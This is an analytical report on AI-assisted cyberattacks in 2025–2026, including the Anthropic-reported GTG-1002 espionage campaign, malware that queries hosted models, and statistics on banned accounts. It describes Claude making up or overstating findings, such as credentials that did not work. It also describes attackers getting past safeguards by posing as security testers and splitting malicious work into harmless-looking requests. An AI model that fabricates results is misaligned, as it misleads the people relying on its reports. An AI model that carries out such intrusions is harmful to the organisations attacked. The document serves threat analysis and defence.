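In October 2025 OpenAI was still describing attackers who "bolt AI onto old playbooks". Its three hacking cases that month involved Russian-, Korean- and Chinese-language operators. The Russian speaker asked some questions that required deep knowledge of Windows and others that a beginner might ask. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so this person asked for harmless-looking components instead. The Korean-language operators used each account for a narrow task, such as adapting a browser extension. Other researchers had linked similar activity to a malware campaign, but OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had produced the malware.

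### Faster attacks without new abilities

When AI makes attackers more productive but gives them no new capability, they carry out the same attacks in less time or at lower cost. An AI-written phishing email uses the same trick as one written by a person. The gain can still matter, because a criminal who sends ten times as many emails will have ten times as many victims if the same share of people fall for them.

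How much an attacker gains from a model depends on which stage of an attack it speeds up. Suppose an attack takes 10 hours of research and writing to prepare, then 30 hours inside the victim's network. Cutting the preparation to one hour reduces the total from 40 hours to 31, so the attacker can carry out about 29 per cent more attacks in the same time. Cutting the 30 hours to three instead reduces the total to 13, allowing about three times as many. Most of the uses that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI first reported were for preparing attacks, which limited how much attackers could gain.

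OpenAI's finding also depends on what counts as new. OpenAI asked whether ChatGPT had given attackers anything they could not have got from public resources. By that test, a model adds nothing when it explains a technique already in a manual. But the ability to use the technique may be new to someone who could never have followed the manual, so the question has to be asked separately for experts and beginners.

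### One extortionist and a coding agent

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal, GTG-2002, who had used AI for the slow part of the attack. The criminal used Claude Code, an agent that programmers use to write software and run commands on a computer, and potentially hit at least 17 organisations in about a month. The organisations included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

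The operator chose the goal, supplied tools and wrote a file of standing instructions with a cover story, preferred methods and a checklist for each new network. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points. During the intrusions, it collected login details, helped the operator reach more important machines, and altered tools that security software had blocked. It then extracted and sorted the stolen records, which included Social Security numbers, patient information and export-controlled defence documents. Anthropic says Claude also made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to enter a network and which data to take.

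The operator threatened to publish the data Claude had stolen, rather than encrypting the victims' files as ransomware gangs usually do. Claude studied each victim's finances to suggest a ransom, and wrote notes with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours and threats tailored to the victim's industry. It also drafted "profit plans" with alternatives, such as selling the data or blackmailing individual donors. Anthropic puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin in one passage, and says in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000. It reports no payments. If all 17 organisations had each paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, a large sum for a month's work but far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

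Anthropic concludes that one person with AI can now have the impact of a criminal team. The range of tasks supports this, since a gang would normally divide the break-in, the data analysis and the negotiation among several people. The number of victims is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how many organisations this operator could have attacked without Claude. The methods were familiar, including stolen passwords and disguised versions of an existing tool.

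The case is also poor evidence of how much AI helps beginners. The instruction file covered attack methods in detail, which suggests that the operator already knew how such attacks work, and Claude's clearest contribution was labour.

### A ransomware seller who depended on Claude

GTG-5004, a seller based in the United Kingdom, is a better example of a beginner. From at least January 2025, the seller advertised ransomware on criminal forums as "for educational and research use only". Prices ranged from $400 for the basic program to $1,200 for a tool that disguised other programs. Anthropic thinks that, without Claude, the seller could not have written the encryption or the parts that hide the malware from security software.

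Anthropic calls the ransomware capable but identifies no victim and no buyer who used it. It judges the seller's skill by what the seller asked Claude to do, a weakness shared by its judgement of the North Korean IT workers. Its judgement of the seller is probably right, though, because the seller apparently needed help even with troubleshooting.

Criminals with little skill could already buy ransomware before language models existed. GTG-5004's customers got much the same product as an expert seller's customers, so AI had mainly made it easier to become a supplier. More sellers and lower prices could still lead to more attacks, though many criminals could already afford $400.

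The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows well but relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a service where people check suspicious files, within two hours of Claude producing the code. The uploads came from Russia, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, so someone may already have been using the malware against victims. Claude's help to this expert differed little from its help to the beginner. Both ended up with working malware, and an analyst could not necessarily tell from the finished program which of them had made it.

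### Malware that sends requests to a model

Some newer malware contacts an AI model over the internet and acts on the answer, whereas ordinary malware carries its instructions inside it. The code or commands can then vary from one infection to the next, which makes it harder for security software to recognise the malware by known patterns. The malware could also respond to what it finds on a device.

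Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first two of these programs in November 2025 and the others in February and May 2026.

| Malware | What the model did | Status | Effect shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini supplied new code to disguise the malware | Experimental, June 2025 | None; it could not compromise a device |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen, an open model from China, wrote commands to gather system information and copy documents | Russian hackers used it against Ukraine, June 2025 | Live use, but no published count of victims or documents |
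| HONESTCUE | Gemini wrote the code that fetches and starts a second program | Probably a proof of concept, September 2025 | No known victims |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini chose where to tap and swipe on an Android phone | Functioning backdoor, extent of use unclear, May 2026 | No published victim count |

PROMPTFLUX had the most ambitious design. One version was meant to have Gemini rewrite the entire program every hour. But its developer had switched off the function that installed the new code, and Google found nothing in the program that would let it break into a device.

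APT28, which overlaps with the group Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, was behind PROMPTSTEAL. In early 2024, Microsoft reported that the group had asked AI models about satellites and simple scripts. Sixteen months later, it was using malware that queried a model, the first time Google had seen this in a live operation. The program was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it requested commands from the model, ran them and sent the results to the attackers. The commands performed routine tasks, and a competent programmer could have written them in advance. The model probably made the malware more variable, but there is no sign that it let APT28 steal anything it could not have stolen otherwise.

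HONESTCUE's requests looked harmless on their own, since plenty of legitimate software downloads and opens files. Google suspected that a single developer or a small group with limited skill had made HONESTCUE, partly because only one account had uploaded the many slightly different samples to VirusTotal.

PROMPTSPY, phone malware that the security company ESET first identified, made fuller use of a model. It sent Gemini a goal and a description of what was on the phone's screen, and Gemini returned the next gesture to make. Early public accounts described only one goal, keeping the malicious app running. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the goal was a separate, changeable part of the program, so operators could probably use the malware for other tasks without writing instructions for every screen layout. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its Play store.

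All four programs relied on a model that somebody else hosted, which gave defenders an extra way to stop them. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY, though PROMPTSPY's operators could send it new access keys. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, reported that September, which queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before it selects its next action and can continue if it loses access to one of them.

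Google announced in November 2025 that attackers had moved beyond using AI "just for productivity gains". The five malware families it listed gave that claim modest support, because only three had been used in real operations and one of those, FRUITSHELL, did not query a model. It only contained text meant to confuse AI-based security systems. The other two were PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT. QUIETVAULT stole programmers' login tokens and then used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. Three months later, Google wrote that it had still not seen state hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities".

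Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, argued in August 2026 that existing tools which analyse a program's behaviour can stop AI-written code before it runs (McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*). Palo Alto Networks sells such tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the reasoning is sound for malware like PROMPTSTEAL, because a program that copies a user's documents to a stranger's server behaves suspiciously whether a person or an AI wrote its commands.

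### Novices, new exploits and the people in between

Two worries about AI and hacking were that AI would turn novices into dangerous attackers and that it would find powerful new ways into well-defended systems. The human-directed cases partly support the first worry. GTG-5004 apparently sold malware without the skill to write it, and HONESTCUE's developer seems to have had limited skill too, but neither has a confirmed victim. The cases with the clearest effects involved skilled attackers, such as APT28 and the hacker who spent nine months attacking Vietnam.

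The attackers in these cases relied on known flaws, stolen passwords and deception, so the cases did not support the second worry. In May 2026, Google first reported a zero-day that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Even then, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers, like other users, most often used models for research and troubleshooting. That November, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) quoted Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, as saying that attackers were mostly "going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale."

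Much of this fits what Brundage and colleagues forecast in 2018, that attacks would become cheaper and hit more targets. It also fits the Medium level in OpenAI's 2023 framework. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated attacks on weakly protected organisations came closest to describing GTG-2002, although a person still directed that operation.

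## The AI-run espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, weeks after describing the extortionist GTG-2002, Anthropic detected a group that had left far more of its hacking to Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported as many as four.

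Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention. But people built the system, chose the targets and approved the riskiest steps, so how autonomous the attack was depends on which tasks one counts.

### How the system worked

The hackers built an agent scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They connected it to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets models use other software. The scaffold divided an attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. It recorded what each copy found, moved the attack from one phase to the next, and used earlier results to write new requests. This let an attack run for days and resume after an interruption without anyone reconstructing what had happened. The hackers posed as employees of legitimate security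 firms testing their clients' defences.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that humans had built this scaffold and that building it was the hardest part. Once it was ready, an operator entered a target and clicked a button.

Anthropic divides the attacks into six phases. People did most of the first phase, selecting targets and starting the system. In the second, Claude surveyed several targets at once and kept separate records for each. During one of the successful intrusions, Claude mapped the victim's internal network and picked out the most valuable systems, such as databases.

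In the third phase, Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested it. It then reported to a human operator, who decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. In the fourth phase, inside the network, Claude collected passwords and other credentials, worked out which systems each one opened, and moved between those systems. Operators reviewed the credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems.

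Anthropic saw the most autonomy in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, the operators told Claude to search databases on its own, extract information and sort it by intelligence value. A person approved the final choice of what to steal. Documentation, the sixth phase, ran throughout the attack. Claude recorded the systems it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of the intrusion, so a new operator could easily take over. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. The notifications mattered partly because banning the group's Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from a victim's network.

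According to Anthropic's shorter web summary of the case, humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that these interventions included "Yes, continue" and "Claude, are you sure?"

### What "80 to 90 per cent" measures

Anthropic's best-known claim about the campaign is that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but its accounts differ on what the figure measures. The full report applies it to "tactical work" and puts the human contribution at 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". The web summary applies it to the whole campaign. In written testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, used it for the share of tasks that Claude had automated. Anthropic says it based the estimate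 on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but it has not published the count.

Anthropic's report gives times for two examples, which allow a rough check. In the table below, the lowest human share assumes the operator was as quick as possible and Claude as slow as possible, and the highest assumes the reverse.

| Example | Claude's time | Human time | Lowest human share | Highest human share |
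|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 2 ÷ 242 = 0.8% | 10 ÷ 70 = 14.3% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 5 ÷ 365 = 1.4% | 20 ÷ 140 = 14.3% |

People therefore accounted for about 1 to 14 per cent of the time. If the jobs that took Claude longest also took the operators longest, the range narrows to about 3 to 5 per cent. This is even less human involvement than Anthropic claims, but it doesn't confirm the claim, because time is a poor measure of work.

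An ordinary network scanner can run for hours without any AI, and Claude probably spent some of its hours waiting for such tools to finish. Counting that time as AI work would exaggerate what Claude added. Jen Easterly, former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote in comments quoted by CyberScoop that outsiders still did not know "which tasks were truly accelerated by AI" and which ones standard tools could have done.

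The examples also leave out the effort of building the scaffold. Suppose the operators made five decisions for each of the 30 targets and spent ten minutes on each decision, for a total of 25 hours. If two programmers had each spent four 40-hour weeks on the scaffold, that would add 320 hours. These figures are invented, but they show how people could spend very little time on each attack and still do a lot of work overall. If the group kept using the scaffold, the hours spent building it would be spread over more targets, so the human share of the work would keep falling.

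The time a decision takes also does not show how important it is. An operator might take two minutes to approve a break-in at a government agency that Claude spent four hours preparing, but that approval determines whether the attack happens. The director of a hacking group with human staff could spend just as little time on each operation and still matter a great deal.

Anthropic's evidence on speed is stronger, though it supports a narrower claim. At the peak, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second. The web summary originally said "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected a day after publication. Even the corrected rate is far too fast for a person typing instructions, which shows that software was running the attack from moment to moment, but a simple script can send requests just as quickly. The kind of work Claude did, such as reading stolen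 data and judging which parts were valuable, is better evidence of its contribution.

Klein and Graham both estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. Graham called this estimate preliminary and described a ten-person team managed by one human operator. If a person supplies 10 to 20 per cent of the effort, one operator can do the work of five to ten people, so the estimate fits the upper end of Anthropic's range. It may just restate the same judgement.

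### Invented findings and ordinary tools

Anthropic reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings during the campaign and occasionally made them up. Claude claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude might report getting into an internal system when it had not.

The operators therefore had to check Claude's claims, which is hard to reconcile with the two to ten minutes they spent in Anthropic's examples. That is enough time to read a summary and approve it, but rarely enough to verify up to four hours of technical work. They may have checked only the most important claims, discovered false ones when the next step failed, or done more checking than the examples include. Anthropic doesn't say how much they checked, which matters because every hour of checking reduced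 what the group gained from automation.

The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools for security testing, including network scanners and password crackers. The code it wrote itself mainly connected these tools to Claude and coordinated them. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. At the same hearing, Royal Hansen, Google's vice president for security engineering, said the attack had in many ways used "commodity tools that we already have".

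The campaign succeeded against four of about 30 targets, or roughly 13 per cent. That rate may be disappointing for a criminal who needs many victims, but one success may be enough for a spy. Some of the intrusions yielded sensitive information, according to The Wall Street Journal. Other attempts might have succeeded later if Anthropic had not interrupted the campaign. Anthropic has not said how many such attempts would normally succeed without AI, so there is no good baseline for judging the 13 per cent.

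Graham said Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Automated monitoring flagged the activity, and staff then investigated. Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman from Rhode Island, asked why detection had taken so long. Graham replied that the attackers had hidden their location and that their individual requests looked harmless until investigators saw them together. An agent can do a lot of damage before anyone recognises such a pattern.

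### Evidence that outsiders could not check

The most damaging criticism of Anthropic's report concerned its lack of indicators of compromise, which security companies usually publish with such reports. These are traces, such as internet addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that in terms of actionable intelligence "there's nothing in the report", and that existing defences already detected the techniques it described. An offensive security specialist known as djnn objected in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* that little of the information was verifiable.

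Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer. Private sharing may well have protected many networks, but everyone else has to rely on Anthropic's account of what happened. The Stack pointed out that the security firm Volexity had published indicators that October for another group it believed was Chinese and using language models.

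TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked to automate* reported that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". He also asked why the models gave the attackers what they wanted 90 per cent of the time. But Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 per cent is the share of the work that AI did, not the share of requests that Claude granted, so Claude could have refused many requests and still done most of the work. Anthropic has not published a refusal rate, which would help to answer Tentler's question.

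#### Was it the Chinese state?

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state had sponsored the group. Graham cited the infrastructure the group used to hide its activity, the resemblance between its targets and those of earlier Chinese operations, and its working hours, which matched the Chinese working day, with breaks for lunch and national holidays. Klein added that the operators worked from nine to six and took weekends off. He said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

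The attackers' office hours suggest a professional group in a particular time zone, but a private company would keep the same hours. The case for state sponsorship therefore rests mostly on the infrastructure and the targets, and Anthropic hasn't published enough detail about either for others to assess. China's foreign ministry accused the company of making the claim without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. The Chinese embassy in Washington also denied involvement. These denials are weak evidence against state sponsorship, since governments routinely deny espionage.

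Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American service when they could build something in-house. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. A researcher known as the Grugq also asked why China's hackers needed Anthropic if the country was doing so well in AI. Graham said the group had used an American model because American models were the best available. The group also went to considerable trouble to hide, which makes little sense if it wanted publicity.

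#### Marketing and politics

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models "out of existence". Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report "marketing guff". Anthropic did have something to gain. In the report, it presents Claude as able to do the work of a team of hackers, then advises companies to use AI for their defences. A month later, Graham cited the case before Congress to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. But Meta also had an interest, because it published open models that stricter rules might have limited.

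A commercial motive is a reason to want better evidence, but it does not prove that the campaign was invented or exaggerated. Parts of the report were also embarrassing for Anthropic. Hackers had deceived Claude and used it against real organisations, and Claude had made up some of its results. A company that only wanted to advertise Claude would probably not have mentioned the false results.

#### What MITRE and Congress added

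MITRE, the American non-profit organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, gave the case its own entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. The entry matches Claude's actions to about two dozen techniques in the catalogue, such as scanning for weaknesses and using stolen accounts. Defenders can use it to find suitable protections, and it supports the view that the individual steps were familiar. However, nearly all of it comes from Anthropic's report, so it does not independently confirm that the attacks happened. MITRE also described the group more cautiously, as having a "likely China nexus", without calling it state-sponsored.

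On 26 November 2025, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Graham appeared in December instead. The committee's letter described the campaign as proof of what a "capable and well-resourced" state group could do with commercial AI, despite strong safeguards. But the letter cites only Anthropic's report and The Wall Street Journal's story, which relied on the company for its account.

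As the story spread, some people made stronger claims than Anthropic had. CyberScoop's article opened by saying the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but that was the number targeted. At the hearing, Magaziner said China had launched the first known AI-powered attack "against our country", while Graham's written testimony had mentioned foreign governments and global companies. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers had not breached any US government body, but declined to say whether they had targeted any. It did not name the companies, so some may have been American.

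### What Anthropic had expected

Anthropic had no formal capability threshold for hacking, but it had described something very close to this campaign. In May 2025 it published the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' abilities and risks that accompanied their release. One cyber threat model in the card concerned AI "significantly parallelizing the operations of elite-level actors", possibly with a scaffold that contained experts' knowledge. Four months later, a well-resourced group used an expert-built scaffold to attack many organisations at once.

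GTG-1002 matched the threat model less closely in severity. The threat model was about scaling up attacks that could cause an economic catastrophe, whereas GTG-1002 stole information from a few organisations. Anthropic's informal scale also had a higher level, for models that could let poorly resourced states operate like the best state hackers or "massively" expand the work of existing experts. Anthropic expected this to happen mainly through expert or superhuman ability in advanced work such as finding new flaws, and GTG-1002 showed no sign of that. But the system card does not define the boundary between "significantly" and "massively", so if one operator really did the work of ten people, either word could apply.

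Anthropic concluded in May that the two models showed no "catastrophically risky capabilities" in hacking. The campaign was not a catastrophe, so it does not disprove that conclusion. It is more useful to ask whether the tests showed that models could run most of an ordinary intrusion.

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had shown many of the skills needed for such a campaign in testing. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* describes an outside evaluation with 48 hacking challenges, carried out when the company was called Pattern Labs. Opus 4 solved 31 and Sonnet 4 solved 25. Opus 4 also solved two of the four challenges that involved several connected machines, which most resembled a real intrusion. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts, so the scores reflect the models' best performance, not their reliability.

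The main weakness was long-term planning. Irregular found that without extensive scaffolding, a small setback could make the models lose track of their goal. In one test, Sonnet 4 could not save a file because the folder did not exist. It created the folder, then abandoned the plan that required the file. In July, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) also warned that the models had trouble keeping to long plans when they met unexpected obstacles.

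GTG-1002's scaffold made up for much of this weakness. It recorded the state of each attack, gave Claude narrow tasks and required a person to approve the riskiest steps. A test of the model alone would therefore have underestimated what the group could do. Anthropic had also tested Opus 4 with a specialised hacking scaffold on three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines each. It reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, and gave no scores in the text. This test was the most relevant to the campaign, but outsiders cannot tell from that description whether the results were a clear warning.

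Other test results are consistent with the campaign's techniques. The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better at spotting security* reports that Sonnet 4 found new flaws about 2 per cent of the time on CyberGym, a test that includes finding unknown flaws in software. A group using a model with that record would do better to look for familiar weaknesses, and GTG-1002 used only familiar techniques.

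Anthropic was surprised mainly by how soon attackers used these skills. It wrote in November that it had predicted continuing progress, but "what has stood out to us is how quickly" this had happened at scale. Klein said that in March 2025, attackers were still copying and pasting text from chatbots. They then used Claude Code to write scripts faster, and by September one group was using it to run most of an intrusion. Models had also improved rapidly in the tests. Graham said that they had failed most basic hacking tasks two years earlier and were beating humans in some competitions by 2025.

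One of Anthropic's warnings came too late to count as a forecast. On 3 October, Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) declared "an inflection point for AI's impact on cybersecurity". Anthropic had already detected GTG-1002 in mid-September, but it did not announce the campaign until almost six weeks after publishing this warning. The announcement cited the recent argument about an inflection point. The threat model from May and the test results from July are better evidence of foresight because Anthropic published them before the attacks.

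### How the campaign compares with other companies' thresholds

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model would be rated High if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. The GTG-1002 campaign came close, since Claude did most of each intrusion and the targets included large technology companies and government agencies. However, the campaign was not fully automated because it relied on human approval, and Anthropic has not said how well protected the breached organisations were. The case still supports the objection, made when OpenAI published the framework, that AI could greatly boost human attackers before it automated whole attacks. OpenAI's broader wording, about removing bottlenecks to scaling, describes the campaign better.

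One criterion in the Google DeepMind framework in force until 22 September 2025 was whether a model could make high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper. Replacing a ten-person team with one operator would cut staff tenfold, but the total saving would be smaller after adding the cost of the scaffold, the checking and the use of Claude. Anthropic has not published enough to calculate that saving, and it is unclear whether a few data thefts would count as high-impact.

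The campaign showed that attackers could get close to the kind of automation OpenAI and Google DeepMind were watching for by using Claude, a model that Anthropic had considered safe enough to sell. It could not show that either company had misjudged its own models, because neither had made Claude. Anthropic has said that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out similar attacks. GTG-1002 is poor evidence for that, because skilled people built the scaffold, which was the hardest part. But others can copy a scaffold, and more attackers adopted similar methods in 2026.

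Without a threshold, Anthropic also had less reason to test thoroughly for hacking. When it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, about a month before the campaign, it explained in the system card that it had run only some of its cyber tests because its policy set no formal threshold. The model solved 18 of 35 challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4, and Anthropic called the improvement incremental. More tests might not have changed its view, since the scaffold mattered as much as the model. Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began developing early warning systems for autonomous attacks after GTG-1002 used Claude to break into real organisations.

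## How AI-run attacks spread during 2026

The scaffold was the hardest part to build for GTG-1002, the group behind the September 2025 espionage campaign. By 2026, other attackers could download one, because programmers had published free agent frameworks, such as PentAGI, for testing an organisation's own defences. Attackers used these frameworks against other people's networks. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals.

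### Four groups and the decisions they kept

Four of Anthropic's cases, all from between December 2025 and August 2026, show how far attackers differed in what they left to the agents.

| Group | What ran unattended | What people decided | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Setting up phishing sites, sending the emails, rebuilding detected malware, copying files from victims' cloud storage | Each target, the moves inside networks, changes to the agents' instructions | More than 20 organisations targeted; hundreds of gigabytes stolen |
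| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters | Searching for exposed login details; exploring networks and copying data for hours or days | General goals, what to sell, whom to extort | Data from thousands of organisations, mostly reached through their software suppliers |
| GTG-10007, a group in China | Hunting for unknown flaws, scanning possible targets, collecting public documents | What to research, how to use the results, hands-on intrusions | About 50 organisations targeted; student and citizen records taken |
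| GTG-50029, one French-speaking activist | Surveying targets, reviewing code, checking findings | Targets, political purpose, what to publish | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

GTG-20006 was the most conventional of the four. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group of Russian state hackers. It targeted Ukrainian officials, European ministries and military drone makers, as one would expect of Russian spies. The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, then spent several days reverse-engineering the software of a drone's vision system, which gave it details of an unannounced product. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority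 in North Africa.

A person chose each of these targets. The attackers automated the support work, which used to occupy many people in an espionage service. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past a new detection faster than defenders can produce the next one, but it gives no figures on how long the rebuilt malware survived in real networks.

The ShinyHunters affiliates gave their agents more freedom. They set a general goal, such as using a stolen password to take data from a network, and let the agent study the network, write programs and keep trying until it succeeded. The affiliates often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. One of them breached a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours,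 with agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, an attacker used a single stolen token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Not all of this automation was AI. A French-speaking affiliate used ten rented machines to download 1.8 million Android apps, then used an existing scanning tool to search them for login details that programmers had left inside. A patient criminal could have done much the same years earlier. Agents helped more after the break-in, when an intruder had to find the valuable parts of a company's systems. This used to take time or experience because every company arranges its systems differently.

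The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held data on tens of millions of passengers. They also claimed they could control electric car charging in the homes of an energy company's customers. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies it was extorting.

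GTG-10007 probably worked from Changsha, in China's Hunan province. Two of its operators were computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and found that it gathered material matching state intelligence priorities, but does not name a state sponsor.

The group's most unusual project used AI agents to look for software flaws, even while the operators were away. The agents examined security products and network devices, proposed flaws, wrote attacks and tested them on the group's own copies. They found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which the operators confirmed in their lab. In one month they also produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in network devices, though Anthropic does not say how many were real. Separately,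 the group tried to break into the same kinds of device at government organisations in several countries.

Anthropic says the operators did hands-on hacking only against victims inside China, though their automated scans covered foreign governments. It also says they retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. An automated workflow may have collected those records, but Anthropic does not reconcile the two statements.

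GTG-50029 is the best evidence that one person can now run a large attack campaign. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist ran the attacks for a month on stolen API keys, using AI agents to survey targets and review code. The agents took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform. The activist then combined stolen material with tens of millions of rows from older data breaches and published a dark-web search service that let anyone look up supporters of the targeted movement by name.

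The activist got into a third of the 42 targets, whereas GTG-1002 got into about 13 per cent of its 30. The higher rate does not show that the activist was more skilled, because party websites are probably easier to break into than the large technology companies and government agencies that GTG-1002 targeted. Anthropic also counted "tracked" targets in the activist's case, which may not include every organisation the activist tried and dropped.

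### What 832 banned accounts show

Anthropic hand-picked these four cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The three researchers, who work on the company's investigations, matched a summary of each account's activity to the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and recorded 13,873 actions in all.

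They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components: the threat the person seemed to pose, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Because the components are added rather than multiplied, an account can score well above zero without a known victim, or even without clear malicious intent. The researchers wanted this because they were trying to decide which accounts deserved attention, but it means the score does not measure damage.

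The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. Their activity also shifted towards work inside victims' networks. Searches for user accounts on a compromised network rose by 8.9 per cent and automated data theft by 6.2 per cent, while phishing fell by 8.6 per cent.

This increase may not mean that dangerous hacking rose by two-thirds. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed. They included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and investigators may have collected more detail on serious cases as the year went on. The medium cut-off can also exaggerate change, because an account that moves from just below it to just above it counts as much as one that moves from 10 to 90. The shift towards work inside networks is more convincing evidence because it concerns what people asked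 Claude to do and depends less on Anthropic's scoring.

Even so, most of these hackers were still using Claude to prepare for attacks. About 67 per cent used it to help with malware, but only 54 of the 832, or 6.5 per cent, used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Part of the difference comes from how the score is calculated, because it gives weight to the harm the model helps with.

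#### Why counting techniques stopped working

Investigators used to judge an attacker's skill partly by how many techniques the attacker used, since each took time to learn. The median account in Anthropic's study used 16 techniques, which the researchers say might have indicated a mature operation five years ago. Attackers can now get the knowledge they need by asking a model.

The number of techniques an account used explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in risk scores (a correlation of 0.27, squared). Technical skill was barely more predictive, with a correlation of 0.28 after the researchers removed skill from the score. Several low-risk accounts used more techniques than GTG-1002, which used 30 and received the maximum score of 100.

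GTG-1002 stood out because its scaffold joined the techniques together and let Claude act on the results. ATT&CK has no entry for that because it catalogues individual actions. It would describe an agent that scans a network, picks a weak machine and breaks into it in the same way as a person who does those things over a week. Guru and colleagues expect scaffolds to become the main difference between attackers as more of them use AI inside networks. This difference may not last long if the scaffolds are free to download.

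### Google's three findings

Google's analysts saw the same change from outside Anthropic's platform. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit let an attacker who had a valid password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool. Well-known criminals were planning to use it against many victims at once, but Google alerted the tool's maker and may have stopped them first.

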